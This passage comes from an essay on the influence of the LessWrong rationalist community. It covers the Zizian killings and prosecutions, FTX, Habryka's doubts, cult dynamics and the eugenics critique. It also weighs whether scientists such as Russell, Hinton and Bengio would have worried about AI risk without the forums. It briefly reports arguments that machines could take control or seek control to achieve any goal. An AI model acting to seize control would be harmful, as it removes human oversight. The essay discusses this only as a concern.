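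| Event | People who died | Person charged | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a landlord, Vallejo, California, 2022 | Emma Borhanian, a member of the group | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Trial postponed several times by February 2026 |
| Shooting in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Rita and Richard Zajko | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko | Charged in June 2026; denies involvement |
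| Killing of the same landlord, January 17, 2025 | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder | Pleaded not guilty |
| Shootout in Coventry, Vermont, January 20, 2025 | Border agent David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt, a member of the group | Teresa Youngblut | Pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty |

Before the first attack, Dao, Leatham and Borhanian were facing eviction from the lot where they lived in converted trucks, according to Courthouse News. In the attack, someone ran a samurai sword through Lind, who shot two of his attackers, killing Borhanian. Lind survived and was due to testify. Hopkins, writing for Open Vallejo, reports that prosecutors accuse Snyder of killing Lind to prevent his testimony. Open Vallejo's *Suspects in killings of Vallejo witness, Vermont Border Patrol agent connected* (2025) revealed that Snyder and Youngblut had applied for a marriage licence two months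 before Lind's death. Prosecutors have charged Zajko with supplying the gun that killed Maland.

WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) lists seven defendants in three states. Their cases are moving slowly. At a Vermont hearing in September, the first in more than a year, the judge worried that prosecutors were taking too long to share their evidence with Youngblut's lawyers (Keays 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). The defence also disputes the official account of the shooting (Keays 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*).

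Courthouse News reported in 2025 that LaSota had not been charged in any of the killings. She faces gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland and will represent herself in the federal case there (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

LaSota did use ideas from LessWrong. Yudkowsky's work on decision theory suggests that someone known never to give in to threats will receive fewer of them. According to Wired, LaSota stretched this into a rule never to back down, whatever the consequences. She also believed that animals matter as much as people, which would make meat-eaters complicit in mass murder. Open Vallejo found writings in which people in the group called their outlook "vegan Sith", after the villains of Star Wars. Someone who held both the rule and the belief about animals could come to see violence as justified.

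Prosecutors have described more ordinary motives, however, involving an eviction, a witness and a daughter estranged from her parents. None of the dead worked on AI, and nobody has shown that any of the killings was meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. LessWrong helps explain how these people met and the language they used much more than why they allegedly killed anyone. Most of its readers knew the same decision theory and did not take it as a reason to kill.

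### Distress, failed work and people who left

Many more people have probably suffered in ways that never reach a court. Someone who believes that AI is likely to kill everyone may find it hard to sleep, save for a pension or decide to have children. Raymond Arnold, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50%, told the Berkeley gathering in 2025 that he didn't think they were going to make it. Duncan writes that Arnold worried his ceremony could no longer help people face extinction in a healthy way, and that those who needed comfort gathered around a firepit afterwards.

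A distressing belief can still be true, as an accurate medical diagnosis can be. But the distress is a real harm, and the writer who causes it may never learn of it. Wentworth thought that Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" essay had brought many people into alignment research. It may also have left others in despair, though nobody seems to have counted them.

Some people changed careers for work that came to nothing. In 2018 MIRI appealed for engineers to join a new, mostly secret research programme. At the end of 2020 it announced that the programme had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to continue. Research often fails, and MIRI deserves credit for admitting the failure. But secrecy made it worse for the staff, who had little published work to show another employer, and left other researchers with almost nothing to build on.

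Other people left because of how the community treated them. In 2023 Time published seven women's accounts of harassment, coercion or assault by men in or around effective altruism. Surveys of people who stayed, such as Open Philanthropy's, are poor evidence about such treatment.

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made, they most often said that it relied too much on theoretical argument, was too insular, and alienated people by expressing weird or extreme views. They also mentioned a lack of independent thought, neglect of policy, and support for leading AI companies that ended up racing each other.

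The experts didn't agree on a single mistake, and some of their complaints conflict. A person who regrets helping the AI companies might well support a pause in development, which others listed as a mistake. The interviewer chose people partly for variety and partly because they were easy to reach, and all of them took the risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Several criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to answer. The list of mistakes is therefore useful for finding problems, but not for judging how common or damaging they are.

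### Habryka's doubts

Oliver Habryka had spent almost a decade building up the community when he began to suspect that it was doing more harm than good. From August 2021, Lightcone ran a shared office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk. Between 500 and 600 people used it, and rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. Lightcone closed the office in March 2023. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and Pace (2023) published the messages they had sent its users to explain why.

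Habryka wrote that he had "great doubts" about whether what he had helped to build was good for the world. He thought FTX was unusual in its scale but not in its causes. He thought the wider movement was often somewhat deceptive, and that it pursued aggressive plans based on naive reasoning about consequences. He also feared that talk of AI risk had sped up AI. In October 2022, before FTX collapsed, he had already written that he worried much of his own recent work had been bad for the world.

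Some of his complaints are about what happens to people inside the community. Several researchers told him they thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley, and many people he had considered promising now wanted to keep away. He had felt pressure to exclude interesting but awkward people from the office, gave in, and later regretted it. Influential people had privately asked him to delete LessWrong posts that might embarrass them or their allies, without publicly arguing against what the posts said. His colleague Ben Pace saw more newcomers who wanted an interesting, well-paid job and fewer who were motivated by doing good.

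This is strong testimony because it went against Habryka's interests and he knew the community as well as anyone, but it is still one person's judgement. He admitted that people whose surroundings become more professional often invent clever reasons for preferring the old days. Readers who were more hopeful about alignment disagreed with him. They argued that if the problem is fairly easy, the benefits of the research outweigh the risk that it speeds up AI. Habryka stayed involved in the community and went on to run Lighthaven, a much bigger venue. When he left the EA Forum, he wrote in *Quick takes* that he had been trying to put "more distance" between himself and effective altruism.

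### Why do such groups form?

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, interviewed people who had been in or close to several troubled groups, including Leverage and the Zizians, to look for a pattern among them. In "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?", a 2025 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs. Some of these groups had done no obvious harm.

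Brennan thinks The Sequences implicitly promise readers that they can learn to think well enough to join the few people who shape humanity's future. No such training exists, as Salamon found at CFAR. Disappointed readers may therefore follow someone who claims to offer it. If they also believe that the world is at stake, hardly any demand seems too great. Brennan found that groups were more likely to go wrong if their members lived and worked together, saw few outsiders, and spent their time analysing one another's minds instead of doing work that could visibly fail.

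Leverage and the Zizians fit this description closely. FTX fits less well. Its leaders shared a penthouse in the Bahamas and believed they were earning money to save the world, but they dealt with customers, investors and markets all day. Brennan also doesn't compare the troubled groups with the many rationalists who share houses, worry about extinction and come to no harm. Without that comparison, nobody can say which of these features is dangerous. Even so, a reader can act on part of the explanation without giving up much, by keeping friends and a source of income outside the group.

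Duncan puts more of the blame on the ideas. In his essay, he links abusive experiments, an interest in race science and sympathy for autocrats to a belief in salvation through superior thinking. The ideas could be a cause of harm even though hardly any of the thousands of people who hold them commit crimes, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. A better test than the number of crimes is whether the harmful act follows from a particular idea. Bankman-Fried's did, if Ellison's testimony is accurate, but the ideas had to be changed a great deal before they led to LaSota's.

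Defenders can also point to warnings in the same writing that should prevent harm, such as Yudkowsky's about crimes for the greater good and Alexander's about trusting clever arguments. But readers can ignore these warnings, and a person convinced that the stakes are enormous has more reason to.

### The charge of eugenic roots

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, trace the trouble to the eugenics of the early twentieth century, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), they argue that effective altruism, rationalism, longtermism, transhumanism and three related movements all descend from eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a leading eugenicist. Gebru and Torres think his successors kept the habit of ranking people by intelligence,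 and that the dream of a superintelligent machine grew out of that habit.

In a 1996 email to a transhumanist mailing list, Bostrom claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised for the email in 2023. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, he briefly considered the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, though he expected genetic engineering to make it irrelevant. Interest in raising human intelligence continues. Habryka listed it in 2022 among the best chances of avoiding extinction, and one of the posts that people had asked him to delete defended work on it.

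Defenders answer that letting people choose enhancement is very different from sterilising them by force. They add that an AI that killed everyone would kill people of every race, so the case for preventing it doesn't depend on anything Huxley or Bostrom believed about intelligence. Both points are sound, but they don't show that people in the field give enough attention to those whom AI already treats unfairly. Researchers can check that part of the charge most easily.

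For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro, who accept Gebru and Torres's history, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none made it a central subject. About 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

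The definitions partly explain these results. Each paper could belong to only one field, and the instructions gave discrimination as an example of an ethics topic, so a paper mainly about racial bias would usually count as ethics even if its author worked on AI safety. The figures do show a real division of labour, but a field can neglect race for many reasons, including that another field already studies it, so they are not evidence that AI safety inherited the neglect from eugenicists. The eugenic history also doesn't help much with the other cases here, since it doesn't explain why Bankman-Fried took his customers' money or why Leverage's staff feared demons.

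### Is the rate of harm unusually high?

Nobody has measured whether rationalists and effective altruists do more harm than comparable people. The answer for killings depends almost entirely on who counts as a rationalist. If prosecutors are right, people in LaSota's circle killed four people: Lind, the Zajkos and Maland. Spread over the ten years from 2016 to 2025, that gives the following rates:

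| Assumed size of the community | Killings per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|
| 3,000, about the number who took the 2016 LessWrong survey | 13 |
| 10,000 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 |

The overall US rate was between about five and seven for most of that period. Well-educated programmers presumably kill far less often than the average American, so even the middle figure could be high for them. But all four deaths involve one small group, which is too little evidence to establish a rate.

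Fraud and mental illness are even harder to compare. Bankman-Fried's fraud was one of the largest in American history, but cryptocurrency companies run by people with no interest in philosophy also collapsed in 2022, and some of their founders went to prison. Taylor's experience might be compared with that of doctoral students, who also do uncertain work under pressure and often report depression. Leverage's staff might be compared with members of new religious movements or employees of intense start-ups. A fair study would choose the comparison groups before counting the cases, and would follow everyone who joined, including those who left quietly.

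## Would the same decisions have been made without the forums?

Evan Hubinger says a LessWrong post helped him choose what to work on, and Jacob Coxon read Bostrom at school, but we can't know what either would have done without the reading. We can only ask what else might explain a reader's decision, and what we would expect to see if that explanation were right.

| Rival explanation | What we would expect to see |
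|---|---|
| Readers were already inclined to act | They cared about doing good before they found the blogs |
| Another site or book would have served | When one source shrinks, others bring in new people |
| Friends and jobs did the work | People who only read rarely act, and people with the right friends act after reading little |
| Progress in AI would have persuaded them | Worry rises when AI improves, even among people who never read the blogs |

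More than one of these can be true of the same person, and each probably explains some decisions.

### Were readers already inclined to act?

Many of the same decisions would have been made without the forums. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of longtermists, Rose reports, people credited "inherent altruism" and "my mom" among the things that had most increased the good they could do. Asked the best age to have first heard of effective altruism or related ideas, respondents gave an average answer of 16, about four years before the typical respondent heard of them. Some who chose an even younger age said they had already been very interested in ethics by then, and a few had been disappointed by how little ordinary charitable activities seemed to achieve.

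People tend to remember their younger selves as more like their present selves than they were, so these memories probably exaggerate how much respondents already thought this way. Many respondents also wished they had heard of the ideas before university because it would have changed what they studied. This is evidence that the ideas affected their decisions, even though their memories seem to suggest otherwise.

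An altruistic temperament also doesn't explain why someone would choose AI. Many mathematicians in 1995 were generous, but almost none of them worked on preventing an AI catastrophe. The forums probably had more effect on which causes their readers chose than on how much they wanted to help. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* similarly distinguishes people whose friends persuaded them of effective altruism from people who already agreed with it and only learned its name from a friend. Without the friend, someone in the second group might have missed little more than the name.

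### Would another site have done as well?

Someone who discovered effective altruism in 2020 would probably have made the same decisions without the forums, because other sources were bringing people in as LessWrong's share of newcomers shrank. According to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 80,000 Hours introduced 17% of newcomers in both 2018 and 2019. Podcasts then grew quickly. They introduced 15.2% of those who got involved in 2020, according to the *EA Survey 2020*, mostly through the American writer Sam Harris, who had interviewed MacAskill. In the *EA Survey 2022*, personal contacts were the most common source, at 22.6%.

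A curious reader had far fewer places to read about effective altruism or AI risk in 2010 than in 2020. 80,000 Hours did not exist, Bostrom had not written *Superintelligence*, and most of the writing on AI risk was in a few papers and on websites run by Yudkowsky's circle. Losing LessWrong would therefore have mattered more to a reader in 2010. Open Philanthropy's surveys mostly miss the earlier readers, so they may leave out the people for whom the site was hardest to replace.

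Some substitutes for the forums also drew on the same few thinkers. Open Philanthropy was surprised by how many respondents had discovered the ideas through Wait But Why, a popular explanatory blog. The blog's post on superintelligence relied on Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Readers could have found that post even if LessWrong had never existed, but it might not have been written without Bostrom's work on AI.

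### Did friends and jobs matter more?

In Rose's count of the largest effects on people's careers, organisations received more credit than individuals, and individuals received about twice as much as written works. If reading alone were usually enough, written works should have received more credit.

Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 40% and 55% of all the credit respondents gave to effective altruism groups, while Princeton and MIT received much less than one might expect. Students at all six universities could read LessWrong equally easily, so this rough comparison suggests a good local group adds something the website doesn't. But some groups were newer than others, and MIT students who entered AI safety through LessWrong wouldn't have given their local group any credit.

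Shares of credit can also mislead, because they have to add up to 100% and counterfactual effects don't. Suppose a student reads an essay, goes to a meetup because of it, and gets a job through someone there. If both the essay and the meetup were necessary, removing either would have prevented the student from getting the job, even if the student gives each half the credit. Suppose another student finds LessWrong and a university group independently, and either would have led to the same job. This student would still have got the job without LessWrong, but might also give it half the credit.

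Open Philanthropy asked people what would have happened without each influence. Their answers would be more useful here than any of the credit scores, but Rose's published analysis of what helped people doesn't include them.

### The warnings before the forums

The main arguments about AI are much older than LessWrong. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Stuart Russell argues in *How Not to Destroy the World with AI* that Turing was right to be concerned but wrong to consider doom inevitable.

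Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, came closer to the modern argument. In a 1960 essay quoted by Wang, he warned that machines would come nearer to dominating us as they became more efficient. He also described what is now called the alignment problem, advising people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want.

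In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, added that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better machines, resulting in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Russell quotes the passage in slides published by the Future of Life Institute, including Good's remark that it was curious how seldom people made this point outside science fiction.

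By 1965, anyone could have put together most of the case that Yudkowsky later made, because three eminent scientists had published the pieces. Yet for decades hardly anyone did research on the problem. This is good evidence that the ideas could have arisen without the forums, but also that a good argument from a famous person isn't enough to get people to work on a problem. Computers were far too weak at the time for the danger to feel close, and a worried student had no group to join. The forums later provided one, and progress in AI made the danger feel closer.

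### Stuart Russell's route

Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, was thinking about AI risk before Yudkowsky wrote about it. The textbook's first edition, published in 1994, had a section on what would happen if the field succeeded. He told Quanta Magazine (*Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, 2015) that he wrote it because other researchers didn't seem to be thinking much about the question. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away with the impression that most of them weren't interested.

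Russell described how his thinking changed on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). The textbook's 1994 section was equivocal, allowing for either a golden age or a loss of control. By the third edition, in 2010, people outside the field such as Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro were worrying about losing control, and the textbook included more of their view. Around 2013 Russell concluded that the field had been thinking about AI the wrong way altogether, because researchers built machines to achieve whatever objective people gave them. He said that people can reset a weak machine with the wrong objective and try again, but that with a machine more intelligent than they are, they are in something like a chess match they will lose.

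Stuart Russell's proposed solution to AI risk came from outside the forums. According to *AI and Uncertainty*, he was listening to a choral piece by Samuel Barber on the Paris Metro in 2014 when he decided that AI should serve the overall quality of human experience. He proposed that a machine should remain uncertain about its goal, because it can't have complete information about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to ask permission and to let someone switch it off, since that person might know about a mistake it had missed.

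Russell therefore knew of Yudkowsky's view before his own changed, and thought it worth including in a textbook, but he doesn't say that it persuaded him. His interest began 15 years before LessWrong did. He would probably have worried about AI anyway, though perhaps later or less publicly.

### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, heard Bostrom's argument years before he acted on it. The New Yorker reported a conversation between the two men in London in 2015. Hinton didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. He feared that governments would use it to terrorise people, but he kept working on it because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

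Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said in interviews that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but had changed his mind for two reasons, both of which came from studying language models. The models had far fewer connections than a human brain but held far more knowledge than any one person. Many copies of a model could also learn different things and share them all at once, which people can't do.

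Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, also knew the argument before he changed his mind. In 2019 he praised Russell's book *Human Compatible* for addressing the problem of machines that do what we ask but not what we intend, which he called "a fundamental challenge for humanity". Yet he dates his change of mind to the winter and spring of 2023, after he had used ChatGPT. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or longer, but now thought it might be only years away.

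Hinton and Bengio had each known a version of the argument for AI risk for years, and each began campaigning when AI systems improved. This is what we would expect if progress in AI was the decisive cause. If LessWrong had never existed, both would very likely still have been alarmed by 2023, provided that AI had advanced as quickly.

### Did the forums prepare the ground?

Even if the forums didn't change these scientists' minds, they may have made it easier for the scientists to explain their worries and organise. Some of the vocabulary came from people in or near the forums. Russell was already using Bostrom's example of a machine that pursues paperclips at any cost in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), months before *Superintelligence* came out. On the 2019 podcast, he rejected "tool AI", the safer kind of AI that Karnofsky had proposed on LessWrong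 in 2012, and said the phrase came from people outside the field. He pointed out that LeCun had developed a very general method while trying to build a narrow tool for reading cheques.

Rationalist writers also borrowed terms from academics. Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped create, credits Russell with the phrase "value alignment problem". In 2023, Hinton warned that gaining more control would help a machine achieve almost any goal, a point Omohundro and Bostrom had made years before. He may have learned it from them, but it is simple enough that he could have worked it out himself.

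The evidence about people is stronger. In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial, and the Future of Life Institute organised it. The institute's co-founders included Jaan Tallinn and Victoria Krakovna, and Krakovna later recommended several LessWrong posts. Thousands of people signed the letter, and by the end of March about 300 research groups had applied for a share of Musk's donation.

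When Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, Open Philanthropy gave it more than $5 million. One of its researchers, Andrew Critch, had co-founded CFAR and worked at MIRI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised the letter calling for a six-month pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Russell and Bengio. Russell told Henshall, a reporter for Time, that expressions of concern like the letter had made governments receptive. Two months after the letter, Hinton and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

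Scientists this famous could have found other organisers. But in 2023 they didn't have to set up an organisation, find funders or recruit younger researchers who already knew the arguments. That probably saved them months when politicians were interested.

The forums may also have put some scientists off the subject of AI risk. In 2014 Russell told GiveWell that concern about advanced machines had long been confined to science fiction and a fringe of the AI community, usually people without strong technical credentials. Researchers may have avoided the subject because of who was discussing it. But Russell's colleagues had shown just as little interest at his workshop in the late 1990s, before LessWrong or Overcoming Bias existed, so the lack of interest can't have begun with the forums.

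### What do the dates show?

The dates can rule out some explanations. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it can't have influenced the 217 people who answered Open Philanthropy's first survey in 2020. Half of those who gave their ages had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas by about 2015.

Before 2014, the people who took AI risk seriously enough to act were mostly in or near Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's circles, including Tallinn, Muehlhauser and Legg. AI systems still struggled with tasks that a small child finds easy, so recent progress gave little reason to worry. The writing is therefore most likely to have made a difference in this period. But people who act on an unpopular argument before almost anyone else are unusual to begin with, so their own inclinations probably also mattered most then.

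Between 2014 and 2022, the forums' influence is harder to separate from other causes. The *EA Survey 2020* found that effective altruists had rated AI risk steadily higher as a cause since 2015. ChatGPT came out too late to explain that rise, but earlier advances could, such as the Go program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Bostrom's book, published at the start of this period, may also have contributed, and people who preferred to fight poverty may have stopped answering the survey.

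After November 2022, interest in AI often led people to the forum. Lightcone's 2024 appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, attributes a large spike in LessWrong's traffic in 2023 mostly to ChatGPT and two pieces by Yudkowsky, one of them in Time. Many of these new visitors were already worried or curious about AI when they arrived. If a survey in 2026 asked them whether LessWrong had influenced them, many might truthfully say yes even though they would have changed careers anyway.

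### How many people would be missing?

The 2023 survey allows a rough estimate for the people Open Philanthropy considered most promising. Between 45 and 85 of them put Yudkowsky's writing or the rest of LessWrong among their four main influences, depending on how many chose both. To estimate how many would be missing without the forums, we subtract those who would have come anyway:

| Share who would have come anyway | People who would be missing |
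|---|---|
| 20% | 36 to 68 |
| One third | 30 to 57 |
| Two thirds | 15 to 28 |
| 90% | about 5 to 9 |

Nobody knows the right share. One third seems too low for people who joined in 2021, when they had many other ways to join, and may be about right for people who joined in 2011. The answer in the last row is one eighth of the answer in the first, so the assumed share matters much more than whether the two groups overlap.

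The table also counts everyone as either present or missing, when many people would have entered the field later. If all 45 to 85 would have entered anyway, but two years later on average, the forums added 90 to 170 years of work, which is a lot for a field that had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022. On the other hand, some of these people took jobs that an equally good applicant would otherwise have filled. And the table leaves out anyone for whom the forums were a necessary step but not among the four largest influences.

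A few powerful readers could matter more than everyone in the table. In its appeal, Lightcone says it expects LessWrong's impact to be "extremely heavy-tailed", with much of it coming from a very small number of decision-makers. It gives the example of someone like Hinton becoming concerned about extinction. But Hinton says the forum didn't change his mind, so he is a better example of how much one person can matter than of LessWrong's influence.

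Karnofsky is a better candidate, since people from Yudkowsky's circle first drew his attention to AI risk. One Open Philanthropy grant, $30 million to OpenAI, would pay 150 researchers for a year at $200,000 each, or employ the 30 to 57 people in the table's second row for roughly three to five years. If Karnofsky would have ignored AI without the community, his change of mind probably mattered more than all of those careers. If Bostrom's book and Russell's support would have persuaded him anyway, most of that effect would have occurred without the community.

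Large effects can also be harmful. Altman said that Yudkowsky played a crucial part in the decision to start OpenAI. If he meant it, and if OpenAI brought dangerous AI closer, the harm from that decision could outweigh all the good done by the researchers the forums recruited.
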